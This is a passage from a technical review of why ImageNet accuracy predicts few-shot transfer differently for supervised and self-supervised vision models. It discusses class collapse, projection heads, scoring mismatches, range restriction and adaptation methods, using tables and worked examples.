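| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, linear classifier | Flowers, linear classifier |
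|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 | 93.6 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 58.5 | 91.2 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| 0.06 | 77.5 | 0.693 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 | 63.2 |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.04 improves ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points but lowers Cars accuracy by 17.8. Raising it further to 0.08 lowers Cars accuracy by another 19.4 points, with no gain on ImageNet. A developer who tuned the temperature using only ImageNet accuracy could easily pick a value that makes the features much worse for other tasks.

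### Why tight classes help on ImageNet and hurt elsewhere

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues calculate class separation as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where the distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The numerator averages this distance over pairs of images from the same class, and the denominator averages it over all pairs. The result is 0 if images of one class are as scattered as images in general, and 1 if every class has shrunk to a point.

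For example, a toy network might have two features and two training classes, sports cars and minivans. Cosine distance depends only on the direction of a feature vector, so an angle is enough to describe each image. Two different models of sports car lie at 0° and 60°, and two minivans lie at 90° and 150°. The average distance within each class is 0.25, counting each image's zero distance to itself. The average distance between the classes is 1, so the overall average is 0.625 and *R*² = 1 − 0.25/0.625 = 0.6.

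Now suppose heavier regularisation pulls each class closer to its existing centre, so that the sports cars move to 25° and 35° and the minivans to 115° and 125°. The within-class average falls to 0.008, the overall average is 0.504, and *R*² rises to 0.98.

This helps with the original task, where the boundary between the two classes is at 75°. Suppose lighting and background scatter the photographs of each car with a standard deviation of 10° in the first network and 5° in the second. Then about 7% of the pictures of the second sports car fall on the minivan side in the first network, and almost none do in the second.

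But the second network is worse for telling the two sports cars apart. In the first network, they are 60° apart with a scatter of 10°, so a boundary halfway between them misclassifies about 0.1% of images. In the second, they are 10° apart with a scatter of 5°, so a halfway boundary misclassifies about 16%.

Collapse hurts new classes only when it shrinks the differences between them more than it shrinks the irrelevant variation. If the scatter had also shrunk to a sixth, from 10° to 1.7°, the error would still be 0.1%. Class separation doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of shrinkage, so it can only measure the harm indirectly.

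To test the benefit for known classes directly, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues replaced the output layers of their ResNet-50s with new ones trained on 40 validation images per ImageNet class. Plain softmax features now did worst, and features with more class separation did substantially better. The results on Pets are consistent with this, since 25 of its 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes and it is the only dataset in the study where slightly higher class separation consistently helped. Networks trained with the alternative losses also mostly did better on altered or unusual pictures of ImageNet's own classes, so they had specialised in the classes rather than in the particular training images.

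### Neural collapse and new classes

Theorists call the extreme case neural collapse. When a classifier trains until it makes no errors on its training images, the features of each class tend to converge on their average. The class averages also spread out until every pair is equally far apart, so two breeds of spaniel end up as far from each other as either is from a lorry. For *K* classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from their common centre, is then −1/(*K* − 1), or about −0.001 for ImageNet.

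Losing these resemblances between classes could matter as much as the shrinking. A new breed of spaniel is easier to classify if spaniel breeds still have similar features. In the nine-loss study, the standard deviation of the cosines between class averages, which would be zero under full collapse, was 0.119 for plain softmax, 0.045 for cosine softmax and 0.011 for squared error.

Those ResNet-50s still misclassified 6–8% of their training images, so none had fully collapsed. With plain softmax, class separation peaked early in training and then fell, while with the alternatives it levelled off or kept rising. So labels push features towards collapse, but how far depends a lot on the recipe.

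Neural-collapse theory also doesn't predict where images of new classes land. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* that a common way of modelling neural collapse treats the features as free variables that needn't be calculated from any image. They instead analysed a network with two layers of weights after one step of training with a squared-error loss, a case simple enough to work out mathematically.

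With two training classes of equal size, training adds a component to the network's random initial features. In a very large network, this component depends on a new image *x* almost entirely through one number, β·*x*, where

$$\beta=\tfrac12(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)$$

and *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂ are the average images of the two training classes. The sign of β·*x* shows which training class the new image resembles more, and its size shows how strongly.

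Suppose images have only two coordinates, and the training classes are dogs, centred on (1, 0), and lorries, centred on (−1, 0). Then β = (1, 0). Wolves centred on (0.9, 0.3) and foxes centred on (0.9, −0.3) both give β·*x* = 0.9. The learned component ignores the second coordinate, so only the random initial features can separate wolves from foxes. Trams centred on (−0.8, 0.1) give −0.8, so training moves them well away from wolves and foxes.

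Yoo and colleagues found that images of a new class cluster more tightly the more they resemble a training class. Two new classes become easier to separate if they resemble different training classes, and harder if they resemble the same one. This would explain why performance is unaffected on Pets but worse on Cars, since ImageNet sorts its cars into only ten classes.

They also checked the prediction on photographs of cars, birds, products and clothing. They removed some of the new classes that shared a training class, and measured how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to its own class. This rate improved by 2.3 points more than when they removed the same number of classes at random. Targeted removal beat random removal in 83% of the comparisons, but in the worst case it was 6 points worse.

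The analysis covers one training step with squared error, a loss that few developers use. In the nine-loss study, networks trained with that loss had collapsed far more than the others. Whether the result extends to longer training and softmax remains an open question. But the analysis includes no label smoothing, dropout or auxiliary head, so it suggests that labels alone can make new classes harder to separate.

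### What training without labels keeps

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervision Can Be a Good Few-Shot Learner*, explain the difference with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write *X* for an image, *Y* for its label and *Z* for its features. They cite a proof that minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising

$$I(Z;Y)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid Y)$$

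where *H* stands for uncertainty. The last term is how much the features vary among images with the same label, so a network can improve its score by making that variation smaller.

A label with 1,000 possible values carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. Once the features identify the class, keeping any other information about the image does not reduce the loss.

A contrastive method such as SimCLR instead maximises the mutual information between the features of two views of the same image. This is a lower bound on *I*(*Z*;*X*), the information the features contain about the image. If all spaniels had the same features, the network couldn't pick out the matching view in a batch with several spaniels, and its loss would go up. So the network has to preserve some of the differences within a class.

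This argument concerns what each loss encourages, and real networks needn't follow it closely. Supervised networks can keep far more than 10 bits, and the class separation of 0.349 for plain softmax shows that their classes remain quite spread out. If supervised features had lost most of the detail within classes, Ericsson and colleagues' supervised ResNet-50 would probably not have won on most of the ordinary photograph datasets. Self-supervised features also lose information, such as exact colour.

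A network can also specialise in a task that uses no labels. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues note that in SimCLR, the settings that worked best for the contrastive task didn't give the best features for a linear classifier. SimCLR's accuracy at picking the right view out of the batch may therefore be a poor guide to transfer, as ImageNet accuracy is for some supervised models.

### Supervised models that transfer well

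If labels inevitably spoiled features, the best models for new classes should all be self-supervised. Luo and colleagues' main comparison of training methods includes six ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. With a nearest-centroid classifier on 5-way 5-shot tasks, they score as follows:

| Training method | Labels | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | yes | 68.4 |
| MoCo-v2 | no | 71.1 |
| Exemplar v2 | yes | 72.6 |
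| DINO | no | 78.3 |
| Cross-entropy | yes | 79.0 |
| BiT-S (another supervised recipe) | yes | 79.8 |

The supervised methods rank both first and last. The choice of method matters much more here than whether it uses labels, at least for average few-shot accuracy.

Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, compared labelled and unlabelled losses more systematically. One of them, supervised contrastive loss, works like SimCLR's but treats all images of a class as matching views. They also trained models on two losses at once, for example

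$$L=L_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{self-supervised}}$$

The few-shot tests used ResNet-18s trained on the 38,000 training images of miniImageNet, with a logistic regression fitted to the frozen features. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy on new miniImageNet classes and the average over 12 other datasets.

| Loss | miniImageNet | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.5 | 60.0 |
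| Cross-entropy, stronger augmentation | not given | 61.3 |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 67.7 | 61.2 |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Cross-entropy + self-supervised | 76.1 | 63.7 |
| Supervised contrastive + self-supervised | 72.8 | 63.5 |

The self-supervised model scored 1.2 points higher than the cross-entropy model on the other datasets. But the contrastive models had trained with stronger augmentation, including colour changes and blurring. With similar augmentation, the cross-entropy model matched the self-supervised one. So in this experiment, the apparent advantage of training without labels came from the training recipe.

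Using labels and a self-supervised loss together clearly gave the best average results. Islam and colleagues write that contrastive methods beat cross-entropy on every dataset, but they report the highest accuracy on CropDiseases for plain cross-entropy (86.6%).

Among ResNet-50s trained on the whole of ImageNet, the supervised contrastive model and both combined models beat cross-entropy on ImageNet itself (77.1–77.5% against 76.6%) and on transfer with a linear classifier. A loss can therefore improve ImageNet accuracy without producing worse features. The best weight for the self-supervised loss still differed slightly, with α = 1 giving the highest ImageNet accuracy and α = 2 the best transfer.

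The contrastive models may have succeeded partly because of the projection head, a small network that developers place between the features and the loss during training and discard afterward. Islam's contrastive models had one, but the cross-entropy model didn't. If the loss makes its inputs collapse by class, most of the collapse can happen in the projection head, while the features before it keep more detail.

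Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, tested this idea on supervised ResNet-50s. They borrowed two techniques from self-supervised learning, the projection head and multi-crop augmentation, which trains the network on several large and small pieces of each picture. They measured transfer with a linear classifier, averaging the log-odds of a correct answer over 13 datasets.

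| Supervised recipe | ImageNet | Transfer (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.6 | 0.10 |
| With multi-crop | 79.7 | 0.25 |
| With multi-crop and projection head, 1 hidden layer | 79.8 | 1.15 |
| Same, 2 hidden layers | 78.6 | 1.31 |
| Same, 3 hidden layers | 77.5 | 1.33 |

Adding a projection head with one hidden layer hardly changes ImageNet accuracy but multiplies the odds of a correct answer on other datasets by about 2.5. Adding more layers improves transfer a little further and lowers ImageNet accuracy. The five models share the same labels, architecture and training images, yet the rank correlation between their ImageNet and transfer scores is only 0.1.

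The gain would probably be smaller over an ordinary supervised model, because the basic recipe uses cosine softmax with a temperature of 0.1, and in Kornblith, Chen and colleagues' experiment transfer was already very poor at 0.08. The team also trained each version only once. But their final models compare well with those from other groups. t-ReX beat a self-supervised DINO ResNet-50 on both transfer and ImageNet, and t-ReX* beat a highly optimised supervised ResNet-50 on both.

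Their measurements only partly support the collapse explanation. Projection heads increased the distance between ImageNet images of the same class, as expected, but multi-crop decreased it and still improved transfer slightly. On the transfer datasets, accuracy had no strong relation to the distance within classes. It was more closely related to sparsity, and features with fewer values close to zero transferred better. This agrees with the nine-loss study, where 93% of the feature values were non-zero with plain softmax and fewer than 25% with cosine softmax or squared error. The problem seems to be loss of detail, which class separation indicates only imperfectly.

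### Applying this to the 2023 result

Neither labels nor mixed training recipes alone can explain all the evidence. Kornblith's 16 retrained networks learned from labels and still showed a correlation of 0.99, so labels don't break the relation by themselves. Mixed recipes don't always break it either, since ImageNet accuracy ranked Ericsson's 13 self-supervised models fairly well on most datasets, even though they share one architecture and differ in their recipes.

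Labels and training recipes probably break the relation together. Labels make it easier to raise a model's ImageNet score without improving its features, and some recipes do this by grouping the features of each ImageNet class more tightly. That doesn't help the model distinguish new classes and may make it worse at it. Developers can't raise the score this way with self-supervised models, because they train them without the labels.

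This may have happened to the models in Luo's comparison, but that is still a hypothesis. It has some support, since Luo's team downloaded its supervised models, as Kornblith's team did when it found a correlation of 0.37. The 2026 follow-up to Luo's study also notes that the ResNet-50 lacked most of the techniques used to train the newer models. If those techniques make the features of each class cluster more tightly, few-shot accuracy could fall as ImageNet accuracy rises. But Luo's team didn't vary the training recipes or measure class separation.

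There are also reasons for doubt. Luo's supervised models all used cross-entropy rather than the most damaging losses, such as cosine softmax. Label smoothing lowered accuracy on Cars by 5.5 points with a linear classifier but by only 1.6 with nearest neighbours, which are closer to Luo's nearest-centroid classifier. With nearest neighbours, it also slightly improved accuracy on a bird dataset. In the nine-loss study, stronger augmentation raised ImageNet accuracy without changing class separation much. However, Sariyildiz and colleagues cite earlier findings that CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, makes features less transferable.

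The pattern across datasets is also mixed. The collapse explanation predicts the least harm where ImageNet has many similar classes, as it does for birds. Luo's newest supervised models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on Birds than on Aircraft or Fungi. But accuracy on Birds started at 93%, and on the logit scale it fell more than on either of the other two datasets.

An experiment could separate the two causes by retraining about ten architectures, from MobileNetV2 to ConvNeXt-L, in three ways:

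1. with labels and a plain recipe,
2. with labels and the same recipe plus label smoothing, dropout and similar regularisers, and
3. without labels, using a contrastive loss.

All three groups would need the same augmentation, projection head and training length. Researchers would then measure every model's ImageNet accuracy with nearest neighbours and its few-shot accuracy on the same 5-way 5-shot tasks. If labels are the cause, few-shot accuracy should fall among the best ImageNet models in both labelled groups. If regularisers are the cause, it should fall only in the second labelled group. If it fell in all three, the architectures or their size would be the likelier cause. There is already some sign of this in the larger iBOT and EsViT models.

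Training thirty networks, several times each, would take a lot of compute. An easier first step would be to measure class separation in the supervised models that Luo and colleagues downloaded, which requires no training. If collapse explains their result, class separation should increase among the models above 77% ImageNet accuracy, and it should predict few-shot accuracy better than the ImageNet score does.

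## Whether supervised and self-supervised models were measured alike

Luo and colleagues scored their self-supervised models on ImageNet with nearest-neighbour classification, but almost certainly scored the supervised models with those models' own output layers. Part of the difference between the two groups could therefore come from the measurement rather than from labels or training recipes.

### Two ImageNet scores and one few-shot test

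Scoring a model by nearest neighbours is a lot like running the few-shot test on ImageNet. In both cases, a new image gets its class from the labelled images with the most similar features, and the features can't be adjusted or reweighted. With one labelled image per class, a single nearest neighbour and the nearest centroid are the same rule, because the average of one vector is the vector itself. The main difference is size, since the ImageNet score uses 1,000 classes with about 500 labelled images each and the few-shot test uses five classes with five each. So for the self-supervised models, Luo and colleagues compared two tests of the same kind on different images.

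An output layer is trained with the rest of the network, so it can learn to ignore irrelevant features, which a nearest-centroid classifier can't do. A supervised model with many such features could therefore score well on ImageNet and badly on few-shot tasks, while a self-supervised model with the same flaw would score badly on both, which strengthens the correlation.

The method used to measure ImageNet accuracy can greatly change the gap between two models. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) scores two DINO models in two ways. With a linear classifier, a ResNet-50 reaches 75.3% and a small vision transformer 75.5%. With nearest neighbours, they reach 69.5% and 72.6%. In Luo's comparison, DINO models with these two architectures are 4.2 points apart on few-shot tasks, which is much closer to the nearest-neighbour gap of 3.1 points than to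 the linear gap of 0.2.

Scoring both groups by nearest neighbours would help separate the possible explanations. If the newest supervised models ranked lower, their output layers had raised their scores despite weak features, and the drop in few-shot accuracy would be partly an artefact of the scoring. If they stayed at the top and still did badly on new classes, the scoring couldn't explain the drop. The second result would be likely if these models cluster ImageNet's classes very tightly, because tight clusters make nearest neighbours more accurate on those classes.

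### Putting both groups on one scale

Luo and colleagues didn't publish nearest-neighbour scores for the supervised models, but they did publish results from a similar test, nearest-centroid, on ImageNet's validation images for every model in both groups. Using those results as the ImageNet scores puts all the models on one scale.

The ConvNeXt models lose most when ImageNet accuracy is measured with the few-shot test instead of the output layers. Among the 35 supervised models, they rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 6th by output-layer accuracy but 4th, 8th, 12th and 17th on the few-shot test. ConvNeXt-T beats ResNet-50 by 6.4 points in output-layer accuracy but is 0.2 points behind it on the few-shot test. Its features seem to separate even ImageNet's classes less well than its output-layer score suggests.

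The next table divides the supervised models into four groups by each ImageNet score and gives each group's average few-shot accuracy on the nine other datasets.

| Supervised models | Ranked by output layer | Ranked by few-shot ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 8 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Next 9 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Next 9 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| Highest 9 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

Few-shot accuracy still falls in the highest group, but by 0.9 points instead of 1.7, so about half of the original fall may come from how the models were ranked on ImageNet.

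The contrast between the two groups also shrinks when five self-supervised models are excluded. These five score below every supervised model on the few-shot ImageNet test. With all models included, the Pearson correlation between original ImageNet scores and average few-shot accuracy is about 0.94 for the self-supervised models and 0.20 for the supervised ones. Without the five, the correlations are 0.74 and 0.47, or 0.71 and 0.37 on the logit scale. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the correlation is still higher for the self-supervised models in both cases.

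Accuracy at choosing among five ImageNet classes is an imperfect substitute for nearest-neighbour scores. The task is easy for these models, and the supervised scores all lie between 91.8% and 99.3%. A test with all 1,000 classes might rank the models differently. Still, the difference in how supervised and self-supervised models were scored probably explains a fair part of the contrast between their results.

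### Five ways to score 26 self-supervised models

In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2025) used 26 self-supervised models pretrained on ImageNet to test which ImageNet score best predicts results on other datasets. According to the supplement, 17 were ResNet-50s and nine were vision transformers of one size, so model size can't affect comparisons within either architecture.

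They scored every model on ImageNet in five ways:

- a linear classifier on frozen features,
- nearest neighbours, with a vote among the 20 closest training images,
- fine-tuning on all the labelled training images,
- fine-tuning on 10% of them, and
- fine-tuning on 1% of them.

They then tested the models on eleven other datasets, using a linear classifier, nearest neighbours and full fine-tuning. Two datasets contain general objects, one contains birds, and three come from a large collection of wildlife photographs labelled by family, genus or species. The other five show the same kinds of object as ImageNet in different styles, such as paintings, sketches and clip art. Because developers usually tune the settings for their own models, the team used one typical set of settings for each procedure across all models.

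The 10% and 1% versions, which Marks and colleagues call "few-shot fine-tuning", differ from the pathologist's few-shot task. One percent of ImageNet is about 13 images for each of 1,000 classes. On the other datasets, the classifiers learned from the full training sets.

The five ImageNet scores ranked the models in mostly the same order. The linear and nearest-neighbour rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Full fine-tuning had the lowest average correlation with the other scores, at 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the 10% version.

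The linear classifier was the best predictor on average across the eleven datasets and the three ways of testing on them, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for nearest neighbours. With 26 models, that difference is too small to be meaningful, so either method is suitable. For fine-tuning on the new dataset, the best predictor was fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet.

The results most relevant to Luo's comparison are those for nearest neighbours on datasets with new categories. The team could predict these very well from nearest-neighbour scores (0.96) and linear-classifier scores (0.94) on ImageNet, but much less well from full fine-tuning scores (0.58). A model's ImageNet score predicts performance better when both tests use frozen features. This supports the idea that Luo's self-supervised correlation was higher because its two tests were similar.

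Using the same procedure on ImageNet and the other datasets doesn't always help. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet predicted full fine-tuning elsewhere only moderately well, at 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles. The other four ImageNet scores all predicted it better. One reason may be that the other datasets are smaller, so fine-tuning on them takes fewer steps, as it does on 10% of ImageNet. Several models also had nearly the same accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet but quite different accuracies elsewhere.

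These findings conflict with an argument that MAE's developers made for judging models by fine-tuning. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), they held that linear-classifier accuracy doesn't correlate with fine-tuning or transfer performance. The disagreement affects which scores developers publish. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) points out that developers of contrastive and similar methods mostly publish linear-classifier scores, while developers of masked-image methods mostly publish fine-tuning scores. The headline ImageNet accuracies of MAE and SwAV therefore probably come from different tests.

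Marks and colleagues also doubt that the training method explains why masked-image models need fine-tuning. Most masked-image models are vision transformers, while most contrastive models are ResNets. DINO and MoCo-v3 are available in both architectures, and for each method, the vision transformer gained more from fine-tuning, relative to its linear-classifier score, than the ResNet. The architecture may therefore explain much of the difference. But this evidence comes from only two methods, and all the masked-image models in the study are vision transformers.

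### Rescaling the features

The almost perfect agreement between linear and nearest-neighbour scores depends on how Marks and colleagues prepared the features. Before classifying, they rescaled every feature to have a similar spread across images. This makes a large difference for some models, because a few of their features have much larger values than the rest or because all the values are too small for the classifier to train well.

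Rescaling raised the linear classifier's top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 10.7% to 75.5% for MaskFeat, a masked-image method, according to the supplement. Top-five accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most probable. For MAE, rescaling raised nearest-neighbour top-five accuracy on wildlife families from 29.4% to 47.3%, but it hardly affected DINO.

Luo and colleagues don't describe rescaling individual features for their ImageNet scores. Their lowest score, 20.7%, is for an MAE model and might have been much higher with rescaling. MAE's few-shot accuracy would probably have risen too, so the correlation might have stayed high, but the group's scores would have been less spread out.

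If linear and nearest-neighbour rankings also agreed this closely for supervised models, the mismatch in Luo's comparison would hardly matter, because an output layer is a linear classifier. Marks and colleagues tested no supervised models, but the ConvNeXt results suggest that the rankings agree less closely for them. A supervised output layer is trained together with the features, which can adapt to it, whereas a linear classifier for a self-supervised model is trained on fixed features.

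### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

ImageNet scores also vary less among the supervised models, which range from 66.1% to 83.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points. The self-supervised models range from 20.7% to 77.3%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation is the same, an effect called range restriction.

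For example, suppose ImageNet accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a large pool of models. Each extra point on ImageNet brings 0.9 points of few-shot accuracy on average, and individual models scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 4.36 points. The line then contributes a variance of (0.9 × 10)² = 81, and the scatter contributes 4.36² = 19. The correlation is the square root of the line's share of the total:

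$$r=\sqrt{\frac{81}{81+19}}=0.90$$

Now suppose a study includes only models from the middle of the pool, whose ImageNet accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, or 30% of the original spread. The line contributes only (0.9 × 3)² = 7.3, but the scatter is still 19:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{7.3}{7.3+19}}=0.53$$

An extra point of ImageNet accuracy goes with the same gain in few-shot accuracy as before. The correlation is lower only because the models differ less in ImageNet accuracy, while everything else that affects few-shot accuracy varies as much as before.

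In general, if *r* is the correlation in the full pool and *u* is the fraction of the spread that remains, the new correlation is

$$r'=\frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

This formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter everywhere. Under that assumption, Luo's self-supervised correlation of 0.94 would drop to about 0.7 if those models varied as little as the supervised ones. The actual supervised correlation is 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.50), so the narrow range probably explains some but not all of the contrast. The comparison is rough because a point of output-layer accuracy isn't equivalent to a point of nearest-neighbour accuracy.

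The effect is even stronger when only the latest models are compared. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) notes that most recent self-supervised methods improve on their predecessors by only about one point on ImageNet. In a pool with a standard deviation of one point, the same formula lowers the correlation from 0.94 to about 0.2. ImageNet accuracy would then be almost useless for ranking the candidates, even if the straight-line relation held across the whole field.

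But range restriction can't by itself explain why few-shot accuracy falls among the best supervised models. Leaving some models out doesn't change the results of the others, so if the true relation is a rising line, few-shot accuracy should still tend to rise with ImageNet accuracy among the best models, however much they scatter. The fall needs another cause, such as specialised features, the mismatch in scoring, or chance.

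The self-supervised models show a hint of the same bend. Among the 12 with ImageNet accuracy above 70%, the correlation is −0.36, whereas range restriction alone would give about 0.3.

### What a few dozen models can show

The correlation of −0.36 is unreliable because there are so few models that one or two can determine the result. Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 66% adds three models and changes the correlation to +0.32.

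Confidence intervals give an idea of how large this uncertainty is. The usual method transforms the correlation into a quantity *z* that has a roughly normal distribution, with a standard error that depends only on the number of models *n*:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Ericsson's comparison has 13 models. For a correlation of 0.80 over that many models, *z* is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.32, so the 95% interval for *z* is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.32, or about 0.48 to 1.72. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.94, so the data would fit a moderate relation about as well as an almost perfect one. With 35 models and the same correlation, the interval would still run from 0.64 to 0.89.

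Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every model as an independent observation. Luo's 35 supervised models come from only eight architecture families, and eight of the 35 are versions of VGG. Models in one family share a design and usually much of their training recipe, so their results tend to be similar. If extra models from the same family added no information, there would be only eight independent observations, and the interval for a correlation of 0.80 would run from 0.22 to 0.96. The effective number of observations is somewhere between eight and 35. Ericsson's 13 models aren't all independent either, since they include two versions each of MoCo, SimCLR and PCL.

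Without the four ConvNeXt models, the supervised correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.59, close to what we'd expect from the narrow range alone. Choosing which models to exclude after seeing the results isn't a fair test, and ConvNeXt is a legitimate part of recent progress on ImageNet. Few-shot accuracy also declines within the RegNetY and Swin families, which this calculation includes. But a conclusion about supervised models in general shouldn't depend so heavily on one architecture.

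The self-supervised group has the same problem near the top. All 12 models above 70% come from DINO, iBOT or EsViT. The four DINO models mostly do better on few-shot tasks as their ImageNet accuracy rises, unlike the EsViT models and the larger iBOT ones. The correlation of −0.36 combines these patterns and would probably change if someone added a fourth method.

Averaging over datasets can also hide opposite trends. The supervised correlation of 0.20 is for average accuracy on nine datasets, but the correlation is 0.69 on MSCOCO's everyday objects and −0.38 on Fungi. For these supervised models, ImageNet accuracy is therefore fairly informative about few-shot accuracy on everyday objects, while on mushrooms a higher ImageNet score goes with lower few-shot accuracy, if anything. The three EsViT models with Swin architectures show the same split. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy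 rises from 77.7% to 80.2% on MSCOCO and falls from 50.8% to 37.7% on Aircraft.

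## Whether the number of labels and the method of adaptation change the answer

The 2023 comparison of ImageNet and few-shot accuracy used a nearest-centroid classifier and, almost certainly, five labelled images per class. The models might rank differently with only one image per class, or if they were fine-tuned. Luo and colleagues argue, based on a separate experiment in the same paper, that the adaptation method does not affect how pretrained models rank.

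### Ranking models and adaptation methods separately

Researchers paired 25 pretrained models with eight adaptation methods and tested nearly every pair on 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine Meta-Dataset datasets. The models range from a four-layer network trained on miniImageNet to CLIP, which learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. Six adaptation methods keep the features frozen, one changes part of the network, and one fine-tunes all of it.

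The paper's definition of order allows for noise. Model *A* ranks no higher than model *B* if, with every adaptation method *i*,

$$\mathrm{Avg}(A,i)-\mathrm{CI}(A,i)<\mathrm{Avg}(B,i)+\mathrm{CI}(B,i)$$

where Avg is the average accuracy and CI is half the width of its 95% confidence interval. In other words, *A*'s interval never lies entirely above *B*'s. Two models have no order only if *A* is clearly better with one adaptation method and *B* is clearly better with another. The same definition applies to adaptation methods, with the roles exchanged.

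Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranking of models does not depend on the adaptation method, nor the ranking of methods on the model. If so, developers can look for the best model and the best adaptation method separately and combine them. In the paper's results, the best combination is the best model (CLIP) with the best method (fine-tuning), at 90.3%.

The claim is nearly right across the whole pool of 25 models, where the rank correlation between nearest-centroid and fine-tuned accuracy, calculated from their results, is 0.99. The six ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet rank in the same order under both methods. In *Vision Backbone Efficient Selection for Image Classification in Low-Data Regimes*, Guerin, Bansal and colleagues (2024) compared two classifiers that use frozen features. They tested 1,322 downloadable models on four datasets with ten labelled images per class, and nearest-centroid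 accuracy correlated strongly with logistic regression accuracy on all four.

Luo's 25 models range from 51% to 83% accuracy with a nearest-centroid classifier, and such a wide range makes a high correlation with fine-tuned accuracy easy to get. Among the four transformers trained on ImageNet, which are within 1.2 points of each other, the rank correlation between nearest-centroid and fine-tuned accuracy is zero. Four models are too few to establish much, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. Still, people usually choose among strong models, and the adaptation method may well affect which of those does best.

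Some published results are also exceptions to the definition. One is a comparison between a ResNet-50 trained with ProtoNet on ImageNet and a much smaller ResNet-12 trained with FEAT, another few-shot method, on miniImageNet. The FEAT model leads by 71.2% to 69.7% with URL, which trains a linear layer on top of the frozen features, but the ProtoNet model leads by 78.4% to 76.8% with fine-tuning. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±0.4 points, too small to explain the reversal, so neither order satisfies the definition. S2M2, another model trained on miniImageNet, also leads the ProtoNet model with URL and trails it with fine-tuning.

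### Supervised and self-supervised versions of one network

The most useful comparison is between three versions of ViT-B, a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. Two are supervised, one with ordinary cross-entropy and the other with a different recipe called DeiT. The third is a self-supervised DINO model. The table gives their average accuracy, with margins of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

| Adaptation method | Cross-entropy, 5-shot | DeiT, 5-shot | DINO, 5-shot | Cross-entropy, 1-shot | DeiT, 1-shot | DINO, 1-shot |
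|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 80.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Logistic regression | 81.1 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| URL | 82.7 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| Partial fine-tuning (eTT) | 85.6 | 84.2 | 86.3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 67.9 |

With five images per class, DINO outperforms the cross-entropy model when the features are frozen, but the cross-entropy model is level or slightly ahead with full fine-tuning. This still counts as a consistent order under the definition, because the two fine-tuned intervals overlap. With one image per class, the cross-entropy model leads with every method, by 2.3 points with a nearest-centroid classifier and 4.3 with fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this change in an appendix and conclude that the ranking of models can depend on the task,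 even if it doesn't depend on the adaptation method.

At one shot, though, the adaptation method also matters. DeiT beats DINO by 1.2 points with full fine-tuning, which is more than the margin of error. DINO beats DeiT with the other six methods tested, but mostly by amounts within the margin of error.

These results weaken the paper's claim that self-supervised algorithms generalise better. That claim is based on nearest-centroid accuracy. For ViT-B, it holds only with five images per class and without full fine-tuning. For ResNet-50 it doesn't hold, because the cross-entropy model beats DINO with every adaptation method at both one and five shots.

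Pretraining with labels does not always help when there is only one example. DeiT learned from labels, but it trails DINO at one shot with every method except full fine-tuning. With a nearest-centroid classifier, the two supervised models tie at five shots but are 3.0 points apart at one shot. They share an architecture and a set of labels, so the difference probably comes from the training recipe.

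### Why one example can reverse a ranking

With few images, the class averages that a nearest-centroid classifier relies on are partly chance. Suppose the true averages of two classes are a distance δ apart, and images scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in each of *D* directions. With *K* labelled images per class, the accuracy is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{2K}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{2D}{K\delta^2}}}\right)$$

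where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The last factor measures how well the line between the two estimated averages matches the true one. It is small when images of one class vary in many directions, and it approaches 1 as *K* grows.

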